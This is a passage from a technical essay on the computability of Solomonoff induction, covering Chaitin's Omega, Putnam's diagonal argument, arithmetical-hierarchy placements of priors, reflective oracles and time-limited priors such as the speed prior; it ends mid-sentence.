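Wood and colleagues fixed the first prediction at exactly one half by altering the prior. A suitable reference machine gives nearly the same prediction without altering the prior. One such machine reads ten bits and, if all ten are 1s, treats the rest of its input as an ordinary universal machine would. Otherwise it copies the rest of its input to its output. This machine is still universal, but given random input it outputs fair coin flips with probability 1,023/1,024. Its first prediction must therefore lie between 0.4995 and 0.5005, whatever the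 remaining programs do. Using this machine divides every hypothesis's weight by 1,024, which adds only about 3.5 to the bound on the total squared error.

The forecaster becomes less certain of the prediction as data arrive, because the history's probability under the coin halves with each bit. After ten bits, that probability is about equal to the most that all the other programs together could contribute, so without further computation the forecaster knows only that the next prediction lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

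### What exact digits would reveal

The interval argument shows that one way of bounding the error fails. To rule out every other general method, we can compare M(0) with the *halting probability* Ω, also called Chaitin's Omega, a well-studied number surveyed in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2017). Ω is the probability that a universal machine eventually halts when coin tosses supply its program. The machine is self-delimiting, meaning that it determines where its program ends from the program alone, so no halting program is the beginning of another. Ω is therefore the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that halt.

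A scaled copy of Ω sits inside M(0). To see this, take a machine that reads a program for such a universal machine, simulates it, and prints a 0 if the simulation halts. If the simulation never halts, the machine prints nothing. It therefore prints a 0 with probability Ω. The reference machine can imitate it after reading a code of some fixed length, say d bits, so

M(0) = 2^(−d) × Ω + R,

where R is the contribution of all the other programs whose output begins with 0.

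Now suppose that someone supplies the first n binary digits of M(0). (If there are two binary expansions, take the one with infinitely many 1s.) These digits settle the halting problem for every program of up to n − d bits:

1. Let q be the number formed by the n digits. M(0) is greater than q, but by no more than 2^(−n).
2. Run the dovetailing procedure until L(0) is greater than q. All the programs that have yet to print a 0 can then add less than 2^(−n) between them.
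3. Consider any simulated program of at most n − d bits that has not halted by this time. If it halted later, it would add at least 2^(−n) to L(0), which is more than the amount that remains. So it never halts.

Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, state the corresponding theorem for Ω, whose first n digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. The loss of d bits here comes from the scaling. *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle* (2016) similarly splits a probability into a simulated machine's share and a remainder, and uses this step to show that the halting probability of a universal machine is random.

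A number is random in this sense if, for any n, no program much shorter than n bits can print its first n digits. M(0) has this property too. Given the first n digits of M(0), a program could list every output of the halting programs of up to n − d bits, then print a string not on the list. No program of n − d bits or fewer prints that string, so no program much shorter than n − d bits can print those n digits of M(0). This agrees with Chaitin's observation, cited in *Differences of halting probabilities* (2016), that if a program can list a set of outputs, the probability that a universal machine produces one of them is random.

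A method for calculating M(0) to any precision would therefore solve the halting problem, and with it a good deal of mathematics. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false if and only if a program that searches for a counterexample halts. Barmpalias reports that, for one particular universal machine, the first 7,780 bits of Ω (about 2,340 decimal digits) are enough to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

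Forecasters rarely want so many digits. Two decimal places correspond to about seven binary digits. At that precision, the derivation gives no information about any program if the code length d is seven or more, so it does not rule out learning the first prediction to two decimal places. Calude and colleagues determined the first 64 bits of Ω for a machine they specified by combining a search through programs of up to 84 bits with a mathematical proof.

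They needed the proof because a lower bound alone rarely determines a digit. In the invented run, L(0) is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary. Adding 0.125 would make it 0.100 in binary, changing all three digits after the point. For Ω, such carrying can change every digit of the lower bound except the 1s before its first 0.

Calude and colleagues recount Chaitin's theorem that the standard axioms of set theory, if everything they prove about arithmetic is true, determine only finitely many digits of Ω. For some universal machines, they determine none. The first limit also applies to M(0), because otherwise a program could search through all proofs and collect infinitely many digits of a random number, which is impossible.

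Late in the run, continuing the procedure for much longer also removes little of the remaining error. Barmpalias describes a theorem about numbers that are both random and lower semicomputable, as M(0) is. Take two such numbers and a program that approaches each from below. The ratio of the two remaining errors tends to a limit that depends only on the numbers, not on the programs. The dovetailing procedure approaches M(0) whether we read its output at round s or at round 2ˢ, so the ratio of the errors at those rounds tends to 1. Continuing from round s to round 2ˢ therefore removes a fraction of the remaining error that shrinks to zero as s grows. The same is true of any other computable way of skipping ahead, although early progress may be fast.

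### A correct table that no general method can find

Suppose a forecaster wants predictions for every history of up to ten bits, rounded to three decimal places. There are 2,047 such histories, counting the empty one, and each prediction is one of the 1,001 values from 0.000 to 1.000. The number of possible tables of predictions is therefore finite, and exactly one table agrees with M throughout. A program can contain that table and print it, so some program makes all these predictions correctly.

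This existence proof is *non-constructive*, meaning it shows that something exists without giving a way to find it. Similarly, either a short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody knows which.

The argument works for any finite set of histories and any fixed precision. But no single program can take the length of the histories and the required precision as input and always print the right table. Such a program would compute M to any precision, and its values for M(0) would solve the halting problem. Compression can't shorten the programs for individual tables much either, because any program that prints a table containing M(0) to n binary digits must be at least n bits long, up to an additive constant.

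The first prediction, M(1), is uncomputable only in the sense that no program can print all of its digits. For any given number of digits, some program prints that many. It may even be possible to prove individual small tables correct, as was done for the 64 bits of Ω. But no program can carry out the general rule, which must work for every history and every precision.

### When to stop refining

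The forecaster eventually has to state a number, but the dovetailing procedure never indicates when to do so. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls this kind of prediction an *anytime algorithm*. The program receives the history and keeps printing new estimates of what comes next.

The forecaster could stop after a fixed number of rounds, or after 2ⁿ rounds for a history of n bits. It could also stop once the estimate has not changed for a million rounds. In the invented run that would have been too early, because the normalised estimate stayed at 0.400 for nearly five million rounds and then jumped to 0.455. Or it could stop when the interval is narrower than 0.01. Any answer it gave would then be accurate to within 0.01, but in the invented run it would never answer, because the interval can't become narrower than 0.2.

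Sterkenburg presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a program can carry out the stopping rule, then the rule and the dovetailing procedure together form one program that turns histories into predictions. No such program is a universal predictor, as the next section explains, so the forecaster loses the universality that made M attractive. If no program can carry out the rule, then the forecaster has no usable method, even though a program can approximate M.

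For each history, the estimate stays within 0.01 of the true prediction after some number of rounds. As with the tables, no general method finds that number. Knowing the digits of Ω in advance would not make the wait manageable. According to Calude and colleagues, the time needed to extract all the halting programs of fewer than n bits from the first n digits grows faster than any computable function of n.

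Real forecasters work to deadlines, such as the arrival of the next bit, but stopping at a deadline doesn't certify the prediction. If a program could produce the schedule of deadlines, the forecaster is again following a computable rule. If no program could produce it, the deadlines might still fall too early, and the forecaster would have no way to check.

It is also not enough for the approximation to be close on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a universal mixture is a small number η. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average weights each history as the mixture does. For every positive η, there are infinitely many computable sources μ for which such a predictor's total squared error can be of order η × 2^(K(μ)). The construction changes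 the predictions only after histories that have very low probability under the mixture. The change therefore adds little to the average divergence, even though μ produces those histories with certainty.

If η is one millionth and the shortest program for such a source is 40 bits long, this expression is about 1.1 million, while the corresponding bound for M is about 14. Both figures leave out constants, but the gap roughly doubles with each additional bit of K(μ). So even a forecaster who could certify a tiny average error would not have M's guarantee, because the error has to be small on the histories that actually occur, and the forecaster doesn't know in advance which those are.

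This suggests that the problem is better described as stopping than as starting. The dovetailing procedure has a short description and can begin before any data arrive, and its first lower bounds may appear within a few rounds. The difficulty comes when the forecaster must turn a rising lower bound, or a ratio that can move up or down, into a definite prediction. It recurs with each new bit, whereas a problem of starting should arise only once. With the specially built machine, for example, only the first prediction is certain to within 0.001.

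A defender of the original objection could answer that a forecaster has not started until it has issued a prediction it has reason to trust. By that definition, starting includes stopping the first computation, and the objection holds for an arbitrary reference machine. But that definition adds a guarantee of accuracy, which is separate from having the prior as a mathematical object or a procedure that approaches it.

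The objection that Solomonoff induction cannot be started applies better to the measure mixture, the version of M that leaves out every program that eventually stops printing. Leike and Hutter prove that for at least one reference machine the measure mixture is not even limit computable, meaning that no program produces guesses that approach the right value for every string. They build the machine so that certain programs print forever only if the answer to a question is yes, and no program can settle all of these questions, even by guesses that it may revise indefinitely. A forecaster using the measure mixture with that machine would therefore have no counterpart to the dovetailing procedure.

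## Why no computable predictor is universal, and how much uncomputable help one needs

If a program decides when to stop the dovetailing procedure, the forecaster follows a single program that turns histories into predictions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no such program can learn every computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis.

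In Sterkenburg's restatement, Putnam claimed that no method of prediction can both eventually detect every computable pattern and be computable itself. Either condition can be met alone, since M learns every computable pattern and a predictor that always gives probability one half is computable. Putnam insisted on computability because he saw an inductive logic as "a design for a 'learning machine'" (quoted in Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*).

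According to Sterkenburg, the condition about patterns can be read in two ways. It may be about nature, which could follow any computable pattern. Or it may be about rival forecasters, who all use computable methods, and require a method that does about as well as any of theirs. The same proof works for both readings, but the readings differ once we allow uncomputable help.

### A pattern that Laplace's rule cannot learn

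Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor. After n bits, k of them 1s, the probability it assigns to the next bit being a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). It learns the bias of any coin. To find a pattern it can't learn, we build a *diagonal sequence*. At each step we compute the rule's probability of a 1, then write a 0 if it is above one half and a 1 otherwise.

| Step | Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit we write | Probability the rule gave that bit |
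|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The bits will keep alternating. After an even number of bits, the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, so Laplace's rule gives 1 a probability of one half and we write a 1. The 1s are then one ahead, so the rule gives 1 a probability above one half and we write a 0. Because the rule counts symbols and ignores their order, its probabilities approach one half even though the pattern is easy to predict. It gives the first six bits a probability of 1/140, less than the 1/64 that a fair coin gives them.

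We could repair Laplace's rule by mixing it, with equal weights, with the hypothesis that the bits alternate starting with a 1. The mixture assigns probability 3/4 to a first bit of 1, so its diagonal sequence begins with a 0. That 0 rules out the alternating hypothesis, and the predictor follows Laplace's rule from then on. Its diagonal sequence is 01101010…, which alternates from the third bit onwards. We could add this sequence to the mixture too, but the new predictor would still be computable and would have its own diagonal sequence.

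The construction works against any computable predictor. A program can't always determine whether a probability is exactly one half, so it instead calculates the probability of a 1 to within 0.1, then writes a 1 if the result is at most 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. The predictor then gives every bit of the sequence a probability of at most 0.6, so these probabilities never converge to 1, the correct value. The sequence is still computable, because a program for it needs only the predictor's program and a short rule for choosing the next bit.

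The sequence is therefore about as simple as the predictor that fails on it. If the sequence's program is 10,000 bits long, M makes at most about 13,900 wrong bets on it, by the bound given earlier. Each computable predictor has patterns that it never learns, although other computable predictors can learn them.

Leike and Hutter use the construction to prove that M is not computable. Suppose it were, and let z be its diagonal sequence. M gives each bit of z a probability of at most 1/2, and its value for the first t bits is the product of these probabilities, so that value is at most 2^(−t). But z would be computable, so M would have to dominate the measure that gives z probability 1. Its value could then never fall below some fixed positive number w. If w is 2^(−50), for example, the two requirements conflict at the 51st bit. (With the rounded comparisons the limit is 0.6^t, and the conflict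 comes at the 68th.)

### Approximating the predictions from below

Predicting with M fails even a weaker version of Putnam's conditions, in which a program only has to approach the predictor from below. M is lower semicomputable, and Levin's class of semimeasures has a member that dominates all the others, but a forecaster predicts with the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approach this ratio from below for every history.

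Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. Suppose some program could do it. We could then build a sequence as follows:

1. Imagine data consisting only of 1s. Using dovetailing, run the estimates of M's probability of another 1 after one 1, after two 1s, after three 1s and so on. M learns this pattern, so the true probability eventually exceeds one half, and sooner or later one of the rising estimates does too.
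2. When an estimate passes one half, say after five 1s, write those five 1s and then a 0.
3. Repeat the search from the history 111110, again imagining that only 1s follow, and continue in the same way for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions must converge to the correct bits. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, a contradiction. The construction works only if the estimates never fall. M's actual estimates can pass one half and later drop below it, so a program can't determine from them when to write the 0.

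No program can approach these ratios from above for every history either. M(x) is a product of such ratios, one for each bit of x, so a program that approached them all from above could also approach M(x) from above. Since M(x) can already be approached from below, M would then be computable.

Leike and Hutter's original proof uses a surprising failure of M on a sequence constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. In this sequence, which Kusum (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, but M's probability for the repeated bit doesn't converge to 1. The odd-numbered bits are chosen using M's predictions, so the whole sequence is not computable and the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it.

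A hybrid hypothesis predicts the odd-numbered bits as M does and gives each repeat probability 1. If a program could approach M's ratios from below, it could do the same for the hybrid's probabilities, so the hybrid would belong to Levin's class and M would dominate it. But M's probability for the first 2t bits, divided by the hybrid's, is the product of the probabilities M gave to the t repeats. Infinitely many of these are below some fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to zero and M doesn't dominate the hybrid.

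Kusum adds that the normalised prior M_norm does learn every deterministic computable pattern of this partial kind. Normalising can therefore improve M's predictions when only part of the data follows a computable rule.

### Moving to stronger oracles

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers every question of a certain kind. A *halting oracle* can determine whether any given program will ever stop. A program with access to one can compute M. To find M(0), for example, it uses the oracle to check whether the running total L(0) will ever pass 0.5 and, if not, whether it will ever pass 0.25, halving the interval each time. Each check is a question about whether a program halts. Since M can be computed to any precision this way, so can its predictions.

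A forecaster who only wants to learn every computable pattern needs nothing further. Under the second reading of Putnam's condition, however, a method must match every rival available to it, and the difficulty returns. Rivals can now use the halting oracle too, and one of them can compute M's diagonal sequence and predict it perfectly. M gives each correct bit of that sequence a probability of at most one half, so after 1,000 predictions it is at least 1,000 points behind that rival on the base-2 logarithmic score.

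To match these new rivals, a predictor must be universal for everything computable with the halting oracle. Putnam's proof still holds if we replace "program" with "program that uses the halting oracle", so the new predictor can't be computable with that oracle. It needs a stronger one, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first. If the rivals can use this oracle too, the same problem recurs. Sterkenburg observes that the proof about approximation from below also carries over to stronger oracles. Kusum states the conclusion for every deterministic oracle, one that always gives the same answer to the same question.

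### The arithmetical hierarchy

The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies yes-or-no questions by the searches they involve. A Σ₁ question has the form "is there an n that passes?", where a program can carry out the check. A Π₁ question has the form "does every n pass?". Σ₂ questions have the form "is there an n such that every m passes?", and Π₂ questions have the form "is there, for every n, an m that passes?". A question is in Δ₂ if we can put it in both the Σ₂ and the Π₂ form, and the other Δ levels work the same way.

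| Level | How to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | A program always gives the answer | Is this number prime? |
| Σ₁ | A search confirms a yes but not a no | Does this program ever stop? |
| Π₁ | A search confirms a no but not a yes | Does this program run for ever? |
| Δ₂ | A program with a halting oracle gives the answer | Is the nth binary digit of Ω a 1? |
| Σ₂ | A search with a halting oracle confirms a yes | Does this program print only finitely many symbols? |
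| Π₂ | A search with a halting oracle confirms a no | Does this program go on printing for ever? |
| Δ₃ | A program with an oracle for all Σ₂ questions gives the answer | Is the nth binary digit of the probability that the reference machine prints for ever a 1? |

Leike and Hutter place a quantity in the hierarchy by asking whether it is greater than a given fraction. Computable quantities belong to Δ₁, lower semicomputable ones to Σ₁, and limit computable ones to Δ₂. Their results for the four versions of the prior are as follows.

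| Prior | Value for a string | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁, not Δ₁ | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ |
| Normalised M | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ | Δ₂, not Σ₁ or Π₁ |
| Measure mixture | Π₂, not Δ₂ | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ |
| Normalised measure mixture | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ | Δ₃, not Σ₂ or Π₂ |

For the two versions of the measure mixture, the negative results ("not Δ₂" and so on) hold only for specially built reference machines.

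The measure mixture, which leaves out the programs that eventually stop printing, is harder to compute than M. A program counts towards M(x) once we have seen it print x, which takes finitely many steps. It counts towards the measure mixture only if it also goes on printing for ever, and whether it does is a Π₂ question. The mixture's value at x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M over the n-bit extensions of x. This sum falls as n grows because more programs stop before printing that many bits, but our estimate of each sum rises as we run the programs for longer. A low estimate may mean that many programs have stopped, or only that we haven't run them for long enough.

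Leike and Hutter construct a machine whose mixture encodes the answers to a hard list of Π₂ questions. For each n, the machine has a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, and then prints zeros for ever if and only if the answer to the nth question is yes. The rest of the machine treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, so for n = 3 everything else contributes equally to 11110 and 00001. The mixture's values for these two strings therefore differ by 1/32 if the answer is yes and are equal if it is no. If computable guesses converged to both values for every n, they would settle the whole list in the limit, which is impossible.

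The normaliser, the probability that the reference machine prints for ever, cancels out of M's predictions, but it makes this version of the prior harder to compute. For a proper measure, bounds from one side also give bounds from the other, as we saw with one-bit strings. So if the normalised mixture were in Π₂, it would also be in Δ₂, which Leike and Hutter rule out for their machine.

Leike and Hutter think an ideal model should at least be limit computable, since an ordinary computer can't approximate anything higher in the hierarchy. M's predictions are limit computable, and they showed earlier that AIXI is too, if its actions may be slightly suboptimal. The measure mixture is not limit computable on machines like theirs.

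Some systems of inductive logic lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Mercier and colleagues consider assignments of probability to sentences about numbers that give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. Defining such an assignment within arithmetic would make it possible to define arithmetical truth there too, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When Mercier and colleagues replace truth with provability, the resulting probabilities fall within the hierarchy but are still not computable.

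### Less help than a halting oracle

Computing M exactly takes the full power of a halting oracle, because its digits could be used to solve the halting problem. But a universal predictor only has to dominate the computable measures, and predictors other than M can do that. The argument that a weaker oracle is enough for this is derived from a standard theorem and is not a published result about M.

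Any proper measure ρ that is at least as large as M on every string dominates everything M dominates, so it is a universal predictor. M_norm is one example. These measures differ in how they distribute M's lost probability, and together they are the measures a forecaster considers if it treats that loss as complete ignorance. In the earlier example, ρ(0) can be anything from 0.50 to 0.80. If we choose 0.60, ρ(00) can be anything from 0.30 to 0.50, because M(00) was 0.30 and M(01) was 0.10. Any choice within the allowed ranges can be extended to longer strings, because M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) ≤ ρ(x).

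We can write each such measure as an infinite sequence of bits that lists its values for all strings to increasing precision. The class of these sequences is *effectively closed*, meaning a program can eventually detect any sequence outside it. If a sequence doesn't describe a proper measure, its values will fail to add up at some precision. If it describes a measure that is too small at some string, the rising lower bound on M will eventually exceed the listed value. The class is not empty, because it contains M_norm.

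By the *low basis theorem*, every non-empty effectively closed class of infinite bit sequences contains a *low* member. A sequence is low if the halting problem for programs that can use it as an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. No sequence from which one could compute a halting oracle is low, because programs that use such a sequence have a harder halting problem. So we could compute the values of some universal measure with an oracle strictly weaker than a halting oracle.

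*Limit complexities revisited* (2008) contains an argument of the same form about sets. A program can list the members of certain sets but can't determine when a list is complete. The possible choices of larger sets that contain these and stay within a size limit form an effectively closed class, so at least one choice is low.

This doesn't conflict with what we found about the digits of M(0), because a forecaster using ρ assigns the lost probability to one bit or the other and never learns how much there was. The measure ρ is therefore universal but not equal to M, and its early predictions may differ considerably from M's.

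The weaker oracle is a *consistent guesser*. Given any program that is supposed to answer 0 or 1, it returns the program's answer, or either bit if the program never answers. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* defines a class of oracles, called PA after Peano arithmetic, by essentially this ability, and notes that the class includes halting oracles but that not every member can decide halting. *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* (2012) places some PA oracles strictly below the halting problem. According to *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019), the PA oracles are exactly those that can compute a member of every non-empty effectively closed class. A reader of the web post *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* points out in a comment that the post's result is a special case of the low basis theorem.

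No program can be a consistent guesser. If one existed, we could write a second program that runs the guesser on the second program's own code and outputs the opposite of the guess.

With a guesser we can build one predictor that works for every computable sequence of bits. We list all programs and use the guesser to get each program's bits in order. This gives every program a complete infinite sequence, with guesses wherever the program would give no answer. We then mix these sequences with the weights 1/(i(i+1)). Because the weights sum to 1 and every sequence is infinite, the mixture's probabilities for the strings of any given length also sum to 1. We can calculate any value of the mixture to any precision by using enough sequences from the start of the list.

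The earlier calculation stalled on a program that tests an unproved conjecture. The guesser may answer 1 for that program whether or not a counterexample exists, so the forecaster gets a definite term for the sum without learning whether the conjecture is true.

### Oracles that answer at random

Work on reflective oracles comes closest to a published version of such a predictor. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them for game theory, where players need to predict one another. A reflective oracle answers whether a given machine, after a given history, outputs a 1 with probability greater than some threshold. The machine may consult the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. If the machine might never output a bit, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 and 1 in some fixed proportion, which completes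 a semimeasure into a measure.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the oracle's randomness with a "liar" machine, which queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle can only be consistent by answering with a fair coin toss.

The same randomness removes the obstacle that Putnam found. For any fixed reflective oracle, the measures defined by machines that use it include every computable measure. Kusum shows that one of these measures dominates all the others and that a machine with the oracle can compute its predictions, so a single predictor meets both of Putnam's conditions relative to that oracle. Kusum's result builds on a construction in Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

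The diagonal sequence now comes from a machine that queries the oracle on whether this predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, then writes the opposite bit. The machine belongs to the class, so the predictor must learn to predict it. If the predictor's probability of a 1 is above one half, the machine is certain to write a 0, and the prediction is off by more than one half. Such errors can occur only finitely often, and so can errors in the other direction. After that the prediction is exactly one half, the oracle answers at random, and its answers approach fair coin tosses, so one half is the right forecast for the diagonal sequence.

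Kusum's predictor also learns the repeated bits that M can fail to learn. Consider the hybrid that copies the predictor on the odd-numbered bits and assigns probability 1 to the repeats. A machine with the oracle can compute the hybrid's probabilities, so the hybrid now belongs to the class and the predictor dominates it. The predictor's probability for the repeated bit therefore converges to 1, no matter how the odd-numbered bits arise.

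*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no reflective oracle is computable, but that at least one is limit computable. It also shows that no single machine can decide the halting problem correctly whichever reflective oracle it is given. A particular reflective oracle could still encode the halting problem. The low basis theorem should provide one that doesn't, because any violation of the conditions for a reflective oracle can be detected after finitely many steps.

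### Incomputability as the price of completeness

Solomonoff answered the objection that algorithmic probability is incomputable by saying that a predictor must be incomputable to be complete, meaning able to discover any computable regularity in the data. Sterkenburg quotes his proposal that algorithmic probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems".

The diagonal argument supports much of this reply. Every computable predictor misses some computable patterns, so a complete predictor has to be uncomputable, whether or not it is a mixture over programs. A critic therefore can't reasonably ask for a computable replacement for M that predicts all the patterns M does.

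An uncomputable predictor need not be complete. One that always forecasts the next digit of Ω with certainty, whatever the data, is uncomputable and learns nothing. The argument also doesn't show that a universal predictor must be as uncomputable as M, since a low measure is just as universal and requires a weaker oracle. M itself is complete only for computable sources, and it never learns its own diagonal sequence, which is limit computable.

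Sterkenburg considers the suggestion that M is the best available compromise between Putnam's conditions, since a program can at least approximate it. He answers that one could equally call M unsatisfactory on both counts. If both conditions are requirements, he thinks we should conclude that there is no universal method of prediction.

A faster computer may bring a forecaster closer to M on the histories it meets, but every computable approximation has a diagonal sequence, so none of them is universal. Neth likewise says that no computable approximation behaves like the Solomonoff priors in the long run.

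The diagonal argument does not prevent a computable predictor from closely matching M on histories up to any fixed length. For example, some program agrees with M to three decimal places on every history of up to a million bits, because a program can contain a finite table of the correct values. That program also has a diagonal sequence, but for the first million bits M predicts it about as badly as the program does.

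## Predictors with limits on program length and running time

A forecaster with a real computer can run only finitely many programs, each for a finite time. The *cut-off prior* is the Solomonoff prior restricted to programs of at most L bits, each running for at most T steps. According to Sterkenburg, the usual way to approximate Solomonoff's method is to impose a finite limit of this kind, especially on the number of computation steps.

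### Fixed limits

To calculate the cut-off prior, the forecaster runs the reference machine for T steps on each of the 2^L inputs of L bits, ending a run early if the machine requires more than L bits. The prior's value for a string x is the number of inputs whose output begins with x, divided by 2^L. A 7-bit program contributes 2⁻⁷ to the prior, as it does in M.

Suppose L is 10 bits and T is 1,000 steps. The forecaster makes 1,024 runs, which take about a million steps. If 300 runs print a 0 first, 200 print a 1 first and 524 print nothing in time, the prior's value is 300/1,024 for the string 0 and 200/1,024 for the string 1. Dividing by their sum gives a first prediction of exactly 0.4 for a 1. The forecaster treats a program that has printed nothing after 1,000 steps as one that never will, so no probability remains undecided.

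The forecaster can also find a single normalising constant by counting. To predict the first 50 bits of a sequence, it keeps only the inputs that make the machine print at least 50 bits within the time limit, and divides by their number. The result is a proper measure on strings of up to 50 bits, the counterpart of the measure mixture, which is harder to compute than M when programs are unlimited. With fixed limits, a program can compute the list of hypotheses, the weights and the normaliser, so the argument that no forecaster can begin fails.

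A predictor that limits programs to L bits and T steps needs about T × 2^L steps. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second would take about 18 minutes if L is 40 and T is 1,000. With the same T and an L of 100, roughly the length of a dozen characters of text, it would take about 40 trillion years. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives a running time of the same form, t × 2^l, for each cycle of AIXItl, a time- and length-limited version of his agent AIXI.

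The forecaster also cannot learn any pattern outside the limits. A machine prints at most one bit per step, so after T bits of data no program qualifies and the prediction is zero divided by zero. The same happens earlier if the data contradict all the programs. M avoids this because, for any data, some program contains the data and copies it to the output, but such a program soon exceeds L bits. Adding a fair coin to the mixture guarantees that a prediction always exists, but on a pattern outside the limits the forecaster will end up predicting one half forever.

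Whether a pattern falls within the limits depends on the reference machine. A limit of 100 bits includes a pattern on a machine where its shortest program is 90 bits, but excludes it on a machine where its shortest program is 190 bits. For M, the same change of machine would only add a constant to the error bound.

A pattern may also have a short program that is too slow. The diagonal sequence of the cut-off prior is an example. If L is 10,000, the program for this sequence can easily be short enough, but it needs about T × 2^L steps to find each bit, so the time limit excludes it.

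### Limits that grow with the data

The forecaster can allow longer programs and more time as data arrive. To see what this achieves, consider a simple rule that always follows one program. It requires a deadline d(n), the number of steps a program may take to print its first n bits, such as n² or 2ⁿ. It also requires a list of all programs in order of length. To predict bit number n, the forecaster does the following:

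1. Run every program of up to n bits for d(n) steps.
2. Ignore any program that contradicts the data so far or has not yet printed n bits.
3. Predict the nth bit of the first program that remains, or a 0 if none does.

Suppose some program of k bits prints the data correctly and, from some point on, always meets the deadline. If the rule makes a mistake after that point, it must have followed a program earlier in the list, because the correct program was available. The new bit contradicts that earlier program, so the rule never follows it again. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of up to k bits, so fewer than 2^(k+1) mistakes remain.

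For a 20-bit program, this bound allows about two million mistakes, whereas the bound for M allows 27. Most of the difference comes from following one program at a time, and the forecaster can do much better by taking a weighted vote among programs.

The forecaster starts by giving each k-bit program the weight 2^(−2k−1), so the weights add up to 1. Only programs that agree with the data so far and meet the deadline contribute to a forecast. After each bit arrives, the forecaster sets the weights of the contributing programs that predicted it wrongly to zero. It then scales up the weights of those that predicted it correctly until they add up to the previous total for all contributing programs. Programs that missed the deadline keep their weights and may contribute to later forecasts. The sum of all weights never grows, so no single weight can exceed 1.

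When the forecaster makes a mistake, the right voters held at most half the voting weight, so each of their weights at least doubles. The correct program starts at 2^(−2k−1) and can therefore double at most 2k + 1 times. Once a correct 20-bit program always meets the deadline, the forecaster makes at most 41 more mistakes. (In the theory of online learning, the occasional absentees in such a vote are called sleeping experts.)

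The running time is still enormous. With a deadline of n² steps, predicting bit number 100 means running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 10,000 steps each. The forecaster can reduce the running time by admitting longer programs more slowly. If it allows only programs of up to log₂ n bits, it runs fewer than 2n programs for bit number n, and bit number 100 takes about 1.3 million steps. But then a 20-bit program can't affect the forecast until bit number 1,048,576, and a 100-bit program can't until bit number 2¹⁰⁰.

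Vladimir Vovk proved a similar result for random sources in 1989, as Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) recount in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. He fixed a polynomial limit on the time for computing a source's probabilities and let the limit on the number of program bits read grow with the logarithm of the data's length. A single polynomial-time predictor then learns every source within these limits. It fails on some sources that only larger polynomial limits would admit.

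Since the rule with deadlines is computable, it has a diagonal sequence, on which every prediction is wrong. By the mistake bound, the mistakes would stop if some program for this sequence met every deadline from some point on, so every such program misses infinitely many deadlines. The obvious program is late because it must run all the programs that the rule runs, for d(n) steps each, before it can write bit n.

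Growing limits therefore never exclude a pattern because its program is too long, only because the program runs too slowly. A deadline of 2ⁿ admits every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any polynomial (it exceeds n¹⁰, for example, from n = 59 on). A longer deadline would admit this rule's diagonal sequence, but the new rule would have a diagonal sequence of its own that it did not admit, so no computable deadline admits all computable sequences.

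### Charging for running time

A predictor can give slow programs less weight instead of setting a deadline. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected to M because it assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A 50-bit program can run for longer than the age of the universe before it prints anything, and M still gives its output a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰.

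His *speed prior* builds on *Levin search*, a procedure by Levin that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length ℓ from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, for each ℓ up to i. A program's time therefore halves with each additional bit of length and doubles with each new phase. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, because 20 plus log₂ 1,024 is 30. By the end of that phase, the procedure has taken about 62 billion steps. Running all programs of up to 20 bits for 1,024 steps each would take only about two billion, but the searcher would have to know both limits in advance.

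Schmidhuber's prior gives weight 2⁻ⁱ to phase i and, within the phase, 2^(−ℓ) to each program of length ℓ that prints the string. Filan and colleagues call it S_Fast and show that, up to a constant factor, it equals

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum covers all minimal programs for x and t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Length counts twice, once in the phase in which a program finishes and once in the weights within the phase. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts it once:

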